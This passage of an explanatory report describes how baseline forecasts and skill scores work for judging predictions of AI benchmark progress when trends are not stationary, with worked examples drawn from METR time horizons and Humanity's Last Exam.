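# Baselines for judging forecasts of AI benchmark progress when trends are not stationary

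## What is a baseline forecast, and when is a trend not stationary?

A baseline forecast, or reference forecast, is a prediction that follows from a simple stated rule and gives other predictions a standard to beat. In work on AI progress, the rule is typically that a test score will stay where it is (a no-change forecast, which meteorologists call persistence) or keep growing as it has been (a trend forecast). Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best score on some test of AI models will go from 30% to 50% within a year, and the score reaches 55%. The error of five percentage points isn't enough to tell us whether the forecast was good. A no-change forecast of 30% would have missed by 25 points, so the forecaster did much better than that baseline. But if the score had risen 24 points the year before, a trend forecast would have predicted 54% and missed by only one point.

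In its guide to verification, the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines accuracy as the agreement between a forecast and what happened, and skill as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. The distinction matters because some weather is easy to predict. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right, but "same as yesterday" is right just as often, so the forecast shows hardly any skill. Professional forecasts can lack skill too. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasting methods, cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than a forecast of no change.

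### Scores, questions and two meanings of "baseline"

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which developers and outside evaluators run AI models to compare them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* likens benchmarks to standardized exams, with math problems, legal questions and texts to summarize. Forecasters mostly care about the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. On an unchanged test, this score cannot fall. It rises in steps, when a developer releases a better model or when someone gets more out of an existing one with better prompts or tools, or more computing time (evaluators call this elicitation).

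In practice, "the frontier" means the best published result, so it also depends on who has tested which models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, warns readers of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases and publishes results for others late.

A forecasting question makes a forecast gradable by specifying the benchmark, the date and the source for the answer, for instance "What will be the highest score on the official leaderboard on December 31?" Some questions ask for a number and others for the probability that the score will pass a threshold. The resolution is the official determination of the outcome.

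A baseline forecast is easy to confuse with a human baseline, which is how well people do on a benchmark. When METR writes that it has human baseline times for certain tasks, it means that it paid people to attempt them and recorded how long they took. Comparing a model with a human baseline doesn't show how well anyone forecast the model's performance. A forecaster can do better or worse than the baseline forecast whether the model is far below human level or far above it.

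### The skill score

The comparison between forecaster and baseline fits into one number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, starts from a more general definition of the skill score as the gain in accuracy over the reference forecast, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would have achieved. Because a perfect forecast has zero error, this definition reduces to the formula above. In Wheatcroft's example, the forecaster misses by 3 units on average and the reference by 4, so the skill score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, meaning the forecaster's average error is a quarter smaller than the reference's. Only a perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that is no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score, with no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training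 page for meteorologists, advises using the standard forecast instead when the score is negative.

In an invented example where a forecaster predicts 50% and the result is 55%, the forecaster's score depends entirely on the baseline.

| Baseline | It predicts | Its error (points) | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 25 | 0.80 |
| Last year's rise of 10 points continues | 40% | 15 | 0.67 |
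| Last year's rise of 20 points continues | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Last year's rise of 24 points continues | 54% | 1 | −4 |
| Last year's rise of 25 points continues | 55% | 0 | undefined |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the score falls sharply toward the bottom. The score divides by the baseline's error, so the ratio grows without limit as that error nears zero. A trend line at 54% gives a score of −4, one at 54.5% gives −9, and one at exactly 55% gives no score at all. On a single question, a near-perfect baseline may just have been lucky. Averaging the errors over many questions before dividing reduces the effect of luck. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples.

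Small samples also bias the skill score in the baseline's favor. Wheatcroft calculates the average skill score, using squared errors over N questions, of one forecaster measured against another of exactly equal quality, where both have independent, normally distributed errors. The average should be zero, but it is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is negative for any finite N above two. For ten questions it is −0.25 (own calculation from the formula). The bias again comes from dividing by the reference's error. A lucky reference makes the denominator small and can raise the ratio without limit, while an unlucky one can lower it only toward zero.

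Wheatcroft advises reporting errors in their own units and comparing forecasters by subtraction. In the invented case, the trend line at 54% beat the forecaster by four points, a comparison that makes sense however small the trend line's error was. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) instead proposes dividing the forecast error by the average error that a simple rule made over the known past of the series. If the benchmark had gone from 0% to 6% to 30% in two years, the no-change rule would have missed by 6 points and then by 24, or 15 on average. The forecaster's miss of 5 is a third of that, and this ratio doesn't depend on how close a trend line came in the following year. None of these methods settles which rule should serve as the baseline, and when scores are trending, that choice matters much more than the arithmetic.

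### Stationary series, and steady rises

OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a series as stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. A stationary series can still rise and fall. One of the textbook's examples is the yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company, which swings up and down in cycles of no fixed length, so the date alone cannot be used to predict whether a given year will be high or low. A series with a trend is not stationary, because its level depends on the date. Stationarity matters to forecasters because, as Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* explains, most statistical forecasting methods rely on the assumption that a series can be made at least roughly stationary through mathematical transformations. Past values of the transformed series are then representative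 of future ones.

Benchmark series are not stationary in four ways: scores rise steadily, their growth rate changes, they hit a ceiling, and maintainers change the test.

A steady rise is the mildest of these. If a score goes 10%, 20%, 30%, its level is not stationary but its yearly change is: ten points every time. Taking changes in place of levels is known as differencing, and OTexts shows it at work on Google's share price in 2015, which was non-stationary while its daily changes were stationary. The same idea gives each of the two simple rules a model of the world in which it is the right forecast. Write *y*ₜ for the score in period *t* and *ε*ₜ for a random surprise that averages zero:

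*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

This is a random walk. The next move is as likely to be down as up, so the best prediction is the last known value, which is the no-change forecast. Now add a constant:

*y*ₜ = *c* + *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

The constant *c* is the drift, the average change per period, and the best prediction is the last value plus *c* for every period ahead. A frontier score on a fixed test moves in only one direction, so a model without drift describes it badly, and a no-change baseline will tend to be too low. But random walks without drift often show long stretches that look like trends, so if a series can move both ways, a few years of rising numbers do not prove that it has drift.

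### Ceilings, and a measure without one

A benchmark score measured as a percentage cannot keep rising at a steady rate. A score that goes from 30% to 55% in one year would, at the same pace, reach 80% the next year and 105% the year after. Growth has to slow before then, so the yearly changes shrink toward zero, and differencing does not produce the stationary series it was supposed to. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual pattern, in which models learn to ace a test almost as soon as it appears, people call it saturated, and somebody builds a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Forecasters are therefore left without a long trend to extend, only many short ones.

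The time horizon is an attempt to get around this. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of task it can handle, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR first needs a human time for each task. For most tasks it pays experts to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; for some it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the AI model several times on every task and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each human time *t*:

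probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability is one half. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Because the horizon is measured in time, it has no upper limit like the 100% on a percentage score, and it can go from one hour to two to four.

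The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI agent works on them. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and error bars that have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction.

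Time horizons also have a ceiling of sorts, which appears as wide error bars. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, evaluators need tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which METR placed at about 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR later marked everything above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A percentage score therefore compresses the differences between strong models, while a time horizon keeps them far apart but measures them very imprecisely. The imprecision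 is easier for a forecaster to work with, but it makes a small error hard to tell from a large one.

### Changes of pace and changes of the test

A structural break is a lasting change in a series' level or growth rate. Differencing no longer helps after a break in the growth rate, because the average change is different before and after the break. Time horizons show what such a break can look like. According to figures that METR (2026) published in January with a revised task set, the frontier horizon doubled every 196 days with the trend fitted to models from 2019 on, every 131 days from 2023 on, and every 89 days from 2024 on. These rates correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 (own calculation). All three are defensible estimates of the trend, but after one year the highest baseline forecast would be almost five times the lowest.

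Breaks in a trend are hard to recognize while they are happening. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or might be a statistical artifact, given intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors) describes better evidence, which METR gathered over 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The test scores of Anthropic's models began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so the size of the break is very uncertain, but the range excludes no change at all.

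People also disagreed about whether the break was a one-time jump or a change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos, an unusually strong Anthropic model, and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. After a one-time jump, a baseline can keep the old growth rate and start from a higher level, but if the pace has increased, a forecast at the old rate falls further behind every month.

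A trend can shift when the test changes, even if the models stay the same. METR's January revision expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With estimates falling for older models and rising for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but says the set measures a slightly different quantity. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others, so estimates at the long end of the scale could well shift again.

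This matters to forecasters because a change of tasks can make a forecast more or less accurate even when nobody's understanding of AI has changed. A prediction of 140 minutes for GPT-5 would have been almost exactly right on the old tasks and about a third too low on the new ones. A trend line fitted to the old estimates would have had much the same problem. METR expects to make further changes to keep up with stronger models, so a forecast of next year's time horizon is partly a forecast of which tasks METR will be using by then.

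## How are reference forecasts for a benchmark score built?

A rule that continues a trend needs a list of past frontier scores, and compiling that list requires several decisions. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched it in January 2025, when the best model scored 8.3%. By February 12, 2026, the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

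### Assembling the frontier series

The compiler first has to decide which questions count. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* is a separate leaderboard for models that cannot read images, covering only the 87% of questions without images. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of a firm that tests models, lists a later version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, in the firm's current index and the original exam among its legacy tests. Switching versions partway could shift the trend, as METR's revised task set did.

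Test conditions also affect the score. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score of April 2026 at 56.8% for models without tools such as web search and 64.7% for models with them. Computing time has a similar effect. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists company-reported scores of 37.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 41.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer. A forecaster who leaves out settings that use more computing time gets a frontier score 3.5 points lower.

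Two organizations can also get different scores from the same model. OpenAI reported 34.5% for GPT-5.2, while the Center for AI Safety got 29.9%, according to 전 in *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, the company's score was lower than the center's, at 37.5% versus 38.3%, so company scores can't be converted into independent ones by subtracting a fixed amount.

After making these decisions, the compiler lists each model's release date and score and keeps only the scores that set a record. GPT-5.2, for example, came out in December 2025 with a lower score than Gemini 3 Deep Think already had, so the company-reported frontier stayed at 41.0%. Evaluators sometimes test a model months after its release. If the compiler enters the result under the release date, the series contains a score that nobody knew at the time. That is fine for a history of progress, but it invalidates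 a backtest, where a forecasting rule may use only what forecasters could have known.

### The formulas

Suppose that the best score on a test was 5% in year 0, 12% in year 1 and 27% in year 2, and that a forecaster predicts 45% for year 3. The three scores are invented and were chosen to lie almost on a straight line on the logit scale, which gives the logit rule below an advantage it might not have on a real series. Below, *y*₀ is the first score, *y*ₙ is the latest, *n* is the number of years between them (here two) and *h* is the number of years ahead.

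**No change.** The forecast is the latest score at every horizon:

forecast = *y*ₙ

Carrying the latest score forward gives a forecast of 27% for both year 3 and year 4. This method involves no estimation, but it requires choosing the date on which to take the latest score. If a new model comes out after a question opens but before the forecaster answers, the forecaster has information that a baseline fixed on opening day doesn't include.

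**Linear drift.** The forecast adds the average past gain for every year ahead:

forecast = *y*ₙ + *h* × (*y*ₙ − *y*₀) ÷ *n*

The drift is (27 − 5) ÷ 2 = 11 points a year, so the forecasts are 38% and 49%. The formula uses only the first and last scores, so the first forecast would still be 38% if the year 1 score had been 20% instead of 12%. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the first score, which may be unusual. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam automatically rejected any question that the models they tried could answer, as Live Science describes, which is partly why the exam started near zero. Choosing how much history to use is a separate problem, since counting from year 1 would raise the drift to 15 points a year and the first forecast to 42%.

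**Regression on release date.** A regression uses all the scores. It draws the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

forecast = *ȳ* + *b* × (*d* − *d̄*), where *b* = Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²

Here *d* is the forecast date, *d*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the release date and score of each record-setting model, and the bars mark averages. In the example, the average date is year 1, the average score is 14.7% and the slope *b* is 11, so the forecast for year 3 is 14.7 + 2 × 11 = 36.7%. The slope equals the drift because the three dates are evenly spaced, but the forecast is lower than the drift forecast because the line passes 1.3 points below the latest score. For about a month and a half after year 2, this baseline would predict a record score below the current one, which cannot happen on an unchanged test. One fix is to use the latest score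 whenever it is higher than the line. Another is to shift the line up so that it passes through the latest score, which in this example gives the drift forecast again.

Release dates are not evenly spaced, so the choice of models affects the regression. Buntz describes six weeks in late 2025 in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model. A regression that includes all three has three points from those six weeks, two of them below the frontier. Using only record-setting models avoids this but leaves very few points.

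**Exponential growth.** This is drift on a log scale. The score grows by the same factor every year, not by the same number of points:

forecast = *y*ₙ × (*y*ₙ ÷ *y*₀)^(*h*/*n*)

The score rose 5.4-fold in two years, or 2.32-fold a year. Continued growth at that rate gives 62.7% for year 3 and an impossible 145.8% for year 4. Capping the forecast at 100% fixes this, but the year 4 forecast then comes from the cap rather than the growth rate.

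**Logit drift.** On the logit scale it is the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, that grow by a constant factor. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each score: *L* = ln(*y* ÷ (100 − *y*)). The three scores become −2.94, −1.99 and −0.99.
2. Add the drift: *L*ₙ + *h* × (*L*ₙ − *L*₀) ÷ *n*. The drift is 0.975 a year, so year 3 comes to −0.02.
3. Convert back: forecast = 100 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*L*)). This gives 49.5%.

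The forecast for year 4 is 72.2%, and later forecasts approach 100% without reaching it. At low scores this rule is hard to distinguish from exponential growth, because the share of wrong answers hardly changes while it is still close to one. In the example, the score grew by factors of 2.4 and 2.25, and the odds by 2.6 and 2.7. Both sets of growth factors look fairly steady, yet the two forecasts for year 3 are 13 points apart. Neither rule works if the first score is 0%, because zero has no logarithm. Deciding which scale suits benchmark scores requires evidence from many series.

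**Damped trend.** Here the yearly gain shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead:

forecast = *y*ₙ + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ) × *b*

The gain *b* is again 11 points, and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *φ* = 0.8, the next two gains are 8.8 and 7.0 points, so the forecasts are 35.8% and 42.8%, and the curve levels off at 71%. Setting *φ* to 0 gives no change and setting it to 1 gives linear drift, so the choice of *φ* determines how much of the trend continues. Damped forecasts can also exceed 100%. With *φ* = 0.9, the curve would level off at 126%. Damping the trend in the logit scores avoids this problem, and with *φ* = 0.8 it gives 44.7% for year 3.

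The last two columns of the table give the skill score of the forecaster who said 45%, for two possible outcomes in year 3.

| Baseline | Year 3 | Year 4 | Skill if outcome is 50% | Skill if outcome is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 27% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Damped trend, *φ* = 0.8 | 35.8% | 42.8% | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Regression line | 36.7% | 47.7% | 0.63 | −0.5 |
| Linear drift | 38% | 49% | 0.58 | −1.5 |
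| Logit drift | 49.5% | 72.2% | −9 | 0.47 |
| Exponential growth | 62.7% | 145.8% | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The forecast misses by five points whether the outcome is 50% or 40%. At 50%, only logit drift is more accurate than the forecast. At 40%, linear drift is more accurate than the forecast and logit drift is less accurate. Small differences in how a reference forecast is built also affect the skill score. The regression line and linear drift have the same slope and differ by 1.3 points, but at an outcome of 40% one gives a skill score of −0.5 and the other −1.5.

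To forecast when a score will reach a given level, one can solve the same formulas for *h*. The example score reaches 50% after 0.7 years under exponential growth, 1.0 under logit drift, 2.1 under linear drift and 3.3 under the damped trend. It never reaches 50% under the no-change rule, so that rule can't serve as the baseline for a question about dates.

A careless choice among these rules can make any forecaster look good. Hyndman (2026), drawing on a review by Christoph Bergmeir, complains in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that papers on new forecasting models routinely compare them with badly tuned versions of standard statistical methods and then claim that the new models perform better. Hyndman recommends a rolling-origin backtest, which applies each rule to the data known at an early date, checks the forecast against what followed, then moves the date forward and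 repeats.

The invented series allows only one round of backtesting for the drift rules. From the scores known in year 1, 5% and 12%, the no-change rule forecasts 12% for year 2, linear drift 19%, logit drift 26.1% and exponential growth 28.8%. The actual score was 27%, so logit drift came closest, as expected on a series built to suit it. A real frontier series on a young benchmark may allow only a few more rounds, so a backtest has to pool many benchmarks to choose between the rules.

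### Precedents, crowds and scenarios

A reference forecast can also come from precedent. The builder picks two levels, say 25% and 50%, and finds the median number of months that earlier benchmarks' top scores took to rise from the lower level to the higher one. Humanity's Last Exam can serve as one precedent. Wu and colleagues date a score of 21.6% without tools to June 2025, and the record reached 48.4% the following February, about eight months later. By that precedent, the invented test, now at 27%, would be close to 50% within a year, much sooner than linear drift implies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

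The weak point of this method is the choice of benchmarks on the list. Benchmarks still between the two levels have no climb time yet, and dropping them leaves only the fast climbers. The leading benchmarks may also be an unusual sample, since developers work hardest on the tests that everyone watches. It is safer to count unfinished climbs as "at least this long so far" and to compare a new test with earlier ones built in a similar way, for instance by removing every question that models could already answer.

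A crowd median is the middle value of many people's forecasts. If five people predict 35%, 40%, 45%, 52% and 70%, the median is 45%, and it would still be 45% if the highest forecast were 95%. Unlike a formula such as linear drift, a crowd can take account of news, such as a model that a company has announced but not released. Someone who beats the crowd has therefore noticed something that other informed people missed, rather than just something that the trend line misses.

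Crowd medians also go out of date. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date in a large survey of AI experts for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. Wording matters just as much, since the same survey's median for the full automation of labor was 2116. The median for a benchmark question therefore has to come from people who answered that exact question at about the same time as the forecaster.

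A published expert judgment can stand in for a crowd forecast if it contains a number and a date. At the benchmark's launch, Humanity's Last Exam called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. If read as a forecast of 50%, this was nine points above the company-reported frontier of 41.0% that December. A no-change forecast from the launch would have missed by almost 33 points, so the 50% forecast has a skill score of 0.72 (own calculation). But "plausible" may have meant a 20% chance or a 60% chance, and the paper did not give 50% as a best guess.

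This problem is worse for scenarios, which are stories of how events might unfold, sometimes with dated levels of AI ability that can be read as forecasts. Authors often write scenarios for reasons other than describing the most likely future. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. A scenario chosen on those grounds may show faster AI progress than its authors expect, so a forecaster who comes closer to the truth has shown little skill. A scenario is a reasonable baseline only if its authors state that its dates are their median estimates.

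### Forecasts from language models

Language models can supply any number of reference forecasts cheaply. Wu and colleagues collected some for benchmark scores as part of CUSP, a set of questions that tests how well models predict scientific results. Most CUSP questions concern results from January 2024 to March 2026, but a part called the Time Capsule asks about the future. In it, six models predicted scores on Humanity's Last Exam at three later dates, starting from the best scores of April 2026. The table gives their predictions in percent.

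| Forecast | No tools, October 2026 | With tools, October 2026 | With tools, April 2027 | With tools, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 74 | 78 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 71 | 72 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59 | 69.5 | 72 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 | 62 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS | 68 | 75 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 68 | 72 | 78 |

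Wu and colleagues do not score these forecasts, but a later result allows a rough check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported on November 9, 2026 that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. This was slightly after the first forecast date, so the October record may have been lower, though another model may also have scored higher than Fable 5.2. If the October record is taken to be 74.2%, the no-change forecast is off by 9.5 points and all six models' forecasts are closer, with errors from 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-4o. The median of the six forecasts, 71%, has a skill score of 0.66 relative to the no-change forecast (own calculations).

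Their forecasts for 2027 already look too low. Four of the six predicted 72% or 73% for April 2027, but Fable 5.2 scored higher than that in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted only 73% for October 2027.

A trend baseline would have erred in the opposite direction. Between the launch and April 2026, the best score without tools rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, or 3.2 points a month. At that pace it would have reached 76% in October. The six models predicted 59% to 68%, so their forecasts all implied a marked slowdown. There is no equally long series here for scores with tools, but adding the same 3.2 points a month to 64.7% gives 84% for October, about ten points above Fable 5.2's score (own calculations, which treat the launch score as one without tools). By this rough estimate, a linear trend was about as far off as a no-change forecast, and the language models were closer than either.

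Some of the answers are impossible because a record score cannot fall. GPT-OSS predicted 75% with tools for October 2026 and 73% for the following April, and DeepSeek R1 predicted that the score without tools would fall from 64% to 62% during 2027. Anyone using such forecasts as a baseline should at least rule out declines. They should also choose the model, the prompt and the number of runs in advance, since each can change the answer.

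The models gave much narrower forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best score was already 94.6% in April 2026, and they predicted between 95.2% and 96.5% for October. A no-change forecast cannot miss by more than 5.4 points, so a forecaster has little room to improve on it.

Wu and colleagues asked the six models when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, would reach 83%. The record was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Their predicted dates were also too late in the rest of CUSP, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Selection probably explains part of the lateness. The dated CUSP events had all happened by March 2026, so a prediction could be years too late but only a limited time too early. The OSWorld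 question has a similar bias, because the first questions of this kind to be settled are the ones where progress came sooner than expected.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models' predicted dates with a simple baseline, which scored much higher. They scored each date as *e*^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months, so the exact month scores 1 and a miss of a year scores 0.30. On events after its training data ended in August 2025, GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. The baseline, which always predicted the average date of those events, scored 0.857, equivalent to a miss of about a month and a half. It benefited from the events all falling within roughly seven months, and nobody could have made its forecast in August 2025, because the average comes from the dates the models had to predict.

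## How does a moving trend distort the comparison with a baseline?

A forecaster who knows only that a benchmark score is drifting upward can usually beat a no-change forecast, and so earn a positive skill score against it.

### What knowing the drift is worth

A random walk with drift shows how large this credit is. Suppose a score rises by *μ* points a year on average, and each year also brings a random surprise with standard deviation *σ*, independent of earlier surprises. After *h* years, the total rise is *μh* plus the sum of *h* surprises. The variances of independent surprises add up, so this sum has variance *hσ*². A no-change forecast misses the whole rise, while a forecaster who predicts a rise of *μh* misses only the surprises. Their mean squared errors are:

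no change: (*μh*)² + *hσ*²

drift only: *hσ*²

Putting these into the skill formula and dividing through by *h* gives the skill of someone who knows the drift and nothing more:

skill = 1 − *hσ*² ÷ ((*μh*)² + *hσ*²) = *μ*²*h* ÷ (*μ*²*h* + *σ*²)

With a drift of 10 points and surprises of 5 points, the skill score is 100/125 = 0.80 at one year and 200/225 = 0.89 at two. The score rises even though the forecaster knows no more about the second year than about the first, and their typical miss grows from 5 points to about 7. It rises because the baseline's typical miss grows faster, from about 11 points to 21. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, and normally distributed surprises, the scores are lower but still rise, from 0.60 to 0.72 (own calculation).

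In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. *Prediction intervals*, a section of a forecasting textbook, gives the standard deviation of a drift forecast's error as *σ*√(*h*(1 + *h*/*T*)), where *T* is the length of the record. The term *h*/*T* accounts for error in the estimated drift, and it is large when the record is short and the horizon long. The table applies this formula to a two-year record. Its last column adds a forecaster who has real information, perhaps about upcoming models, and can therefore remove a fifth of the squared error that the surprises cause. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

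| Horizon | Squared error of no change | Skill from known drift | Skill from drift estimated over two years | Skill with known drift and real information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 125 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 450 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 4 years | 1,700 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Against a no-change baseline, real information adds 0.10 to a forecaster's score at three months but only about 0.01 at four years. Against a drift baseline, it adds 0.20 at every horizon. A no-change baseline therefore makes all forecasters look better than they are and makes good ones hard to tell from mediocre ones, especially on long-range questions, where people most want to know whom to trust.

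Under the same assumptions, a no-change baseline still beats an estimated drift when the drift is weak, specifically when *μ* is smaller than *σ*/√*T*, because the error in the estimate is then larger than the drift. With surprises of 5 points and a two-year record, the threshold is 3.5 points a year at any horizon (own calculation). Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports that meteorologists generally agree that the most accurate naive method should serve as the reference. Murphy adds that a weighted mix of two naive methods can be more accurate than either, and that using the mix as the reference lowers everybody's skill scores. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to continue only part of the estimated drift, with a larger part when the drift is stronger relative to the noise.

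All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. When the drift changes, a straight-line trend may do no better than a no-change forecast, as in the rough check on Humanity's Last Exam.

### When growth speeds up

Replacing the no-change baseline with a trend stops forecasters from getting credit for knowing the drift, but it creates another problem when the pace changes. Suppose scores on a group of benchmarks have risen 10 points a year. The trend baseline predicts another 10-point rise, while a forecaster predicts a 15-point rise every year for every benchmark.

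| Actual growth | Trend baseline's error | Forecaster's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 5 | 10 | −1 |

The forecaster did the same thing in both cases. They habitually guess high, which beats the baseline whenever growth is above 12.5 points, halfway between the two predictions. They don't even need to guess high by the right amount. If growth is 20 points, every prediction between 10 and 30 beats the baseline, including 29, which is too high by almost as much as the baseline is too low.

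Testing a forecaster on more benchmarks does not help much to tell skill from luck if the benchmarks all speed up together. Suppose the forecaster beats the trend on all twenty benchmarks. If each result were an independent coin flip, the odds against this would be about a million to one. But if a single cause, such as a better training method that every company adopts, raises all twenty scores, the chance of winning by luck is the chance of a speed-up. Testing over more periods helps more. If scores grow by 20 points in one year and 5 in another, the forecaster and the baseline both miss by 15 points in total, so the skill score is zero.

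This distortion matters for AI because its measured growth rate has changed within the past few years, and because people tend to ask who was right just after a surprise. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly that timing can mislead. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that an ideal forecaster can see in advance and a part that nobody can, and the unseen part has twice the variance. An "extremist" sees the same part as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

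A very high outcome is usually due in large part to something no forecaster could observe. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high, so it is slightly closer (own calculation from Lerch and colleagues' formula). Scoring forecasters only after extreme events therefore rewards those who always predict them. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08. They advise against selecting cases by outcome. Selecting them by forecast is safe, so an evaluator can check how all the predictions of fast growth turned out, but shouldn't check only who did best in the years when growth was fast.

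*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. It supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The forecasts covered interest rates and inflation each quarter for three years, and the forecasters who had succeeded with bold forecasts were the worst over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. One economist correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand. The same economist had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

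A bold forecast of AI progress may still be a good one. Someone who habitually predicts high and someone who has good reasons to expect a speed-up may give the same number this year, so their scores can't tell us which is which. We can distinguish them by whether their forecasts change. The first person will predict 15 points again next year, even for benchmarks that are slowing down. The second should at some point predict less than the trend, and should be right more often than not when they do. We can't test this with a record that covers only a period of acceleration.

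### Pooling fast and slow benchmarks

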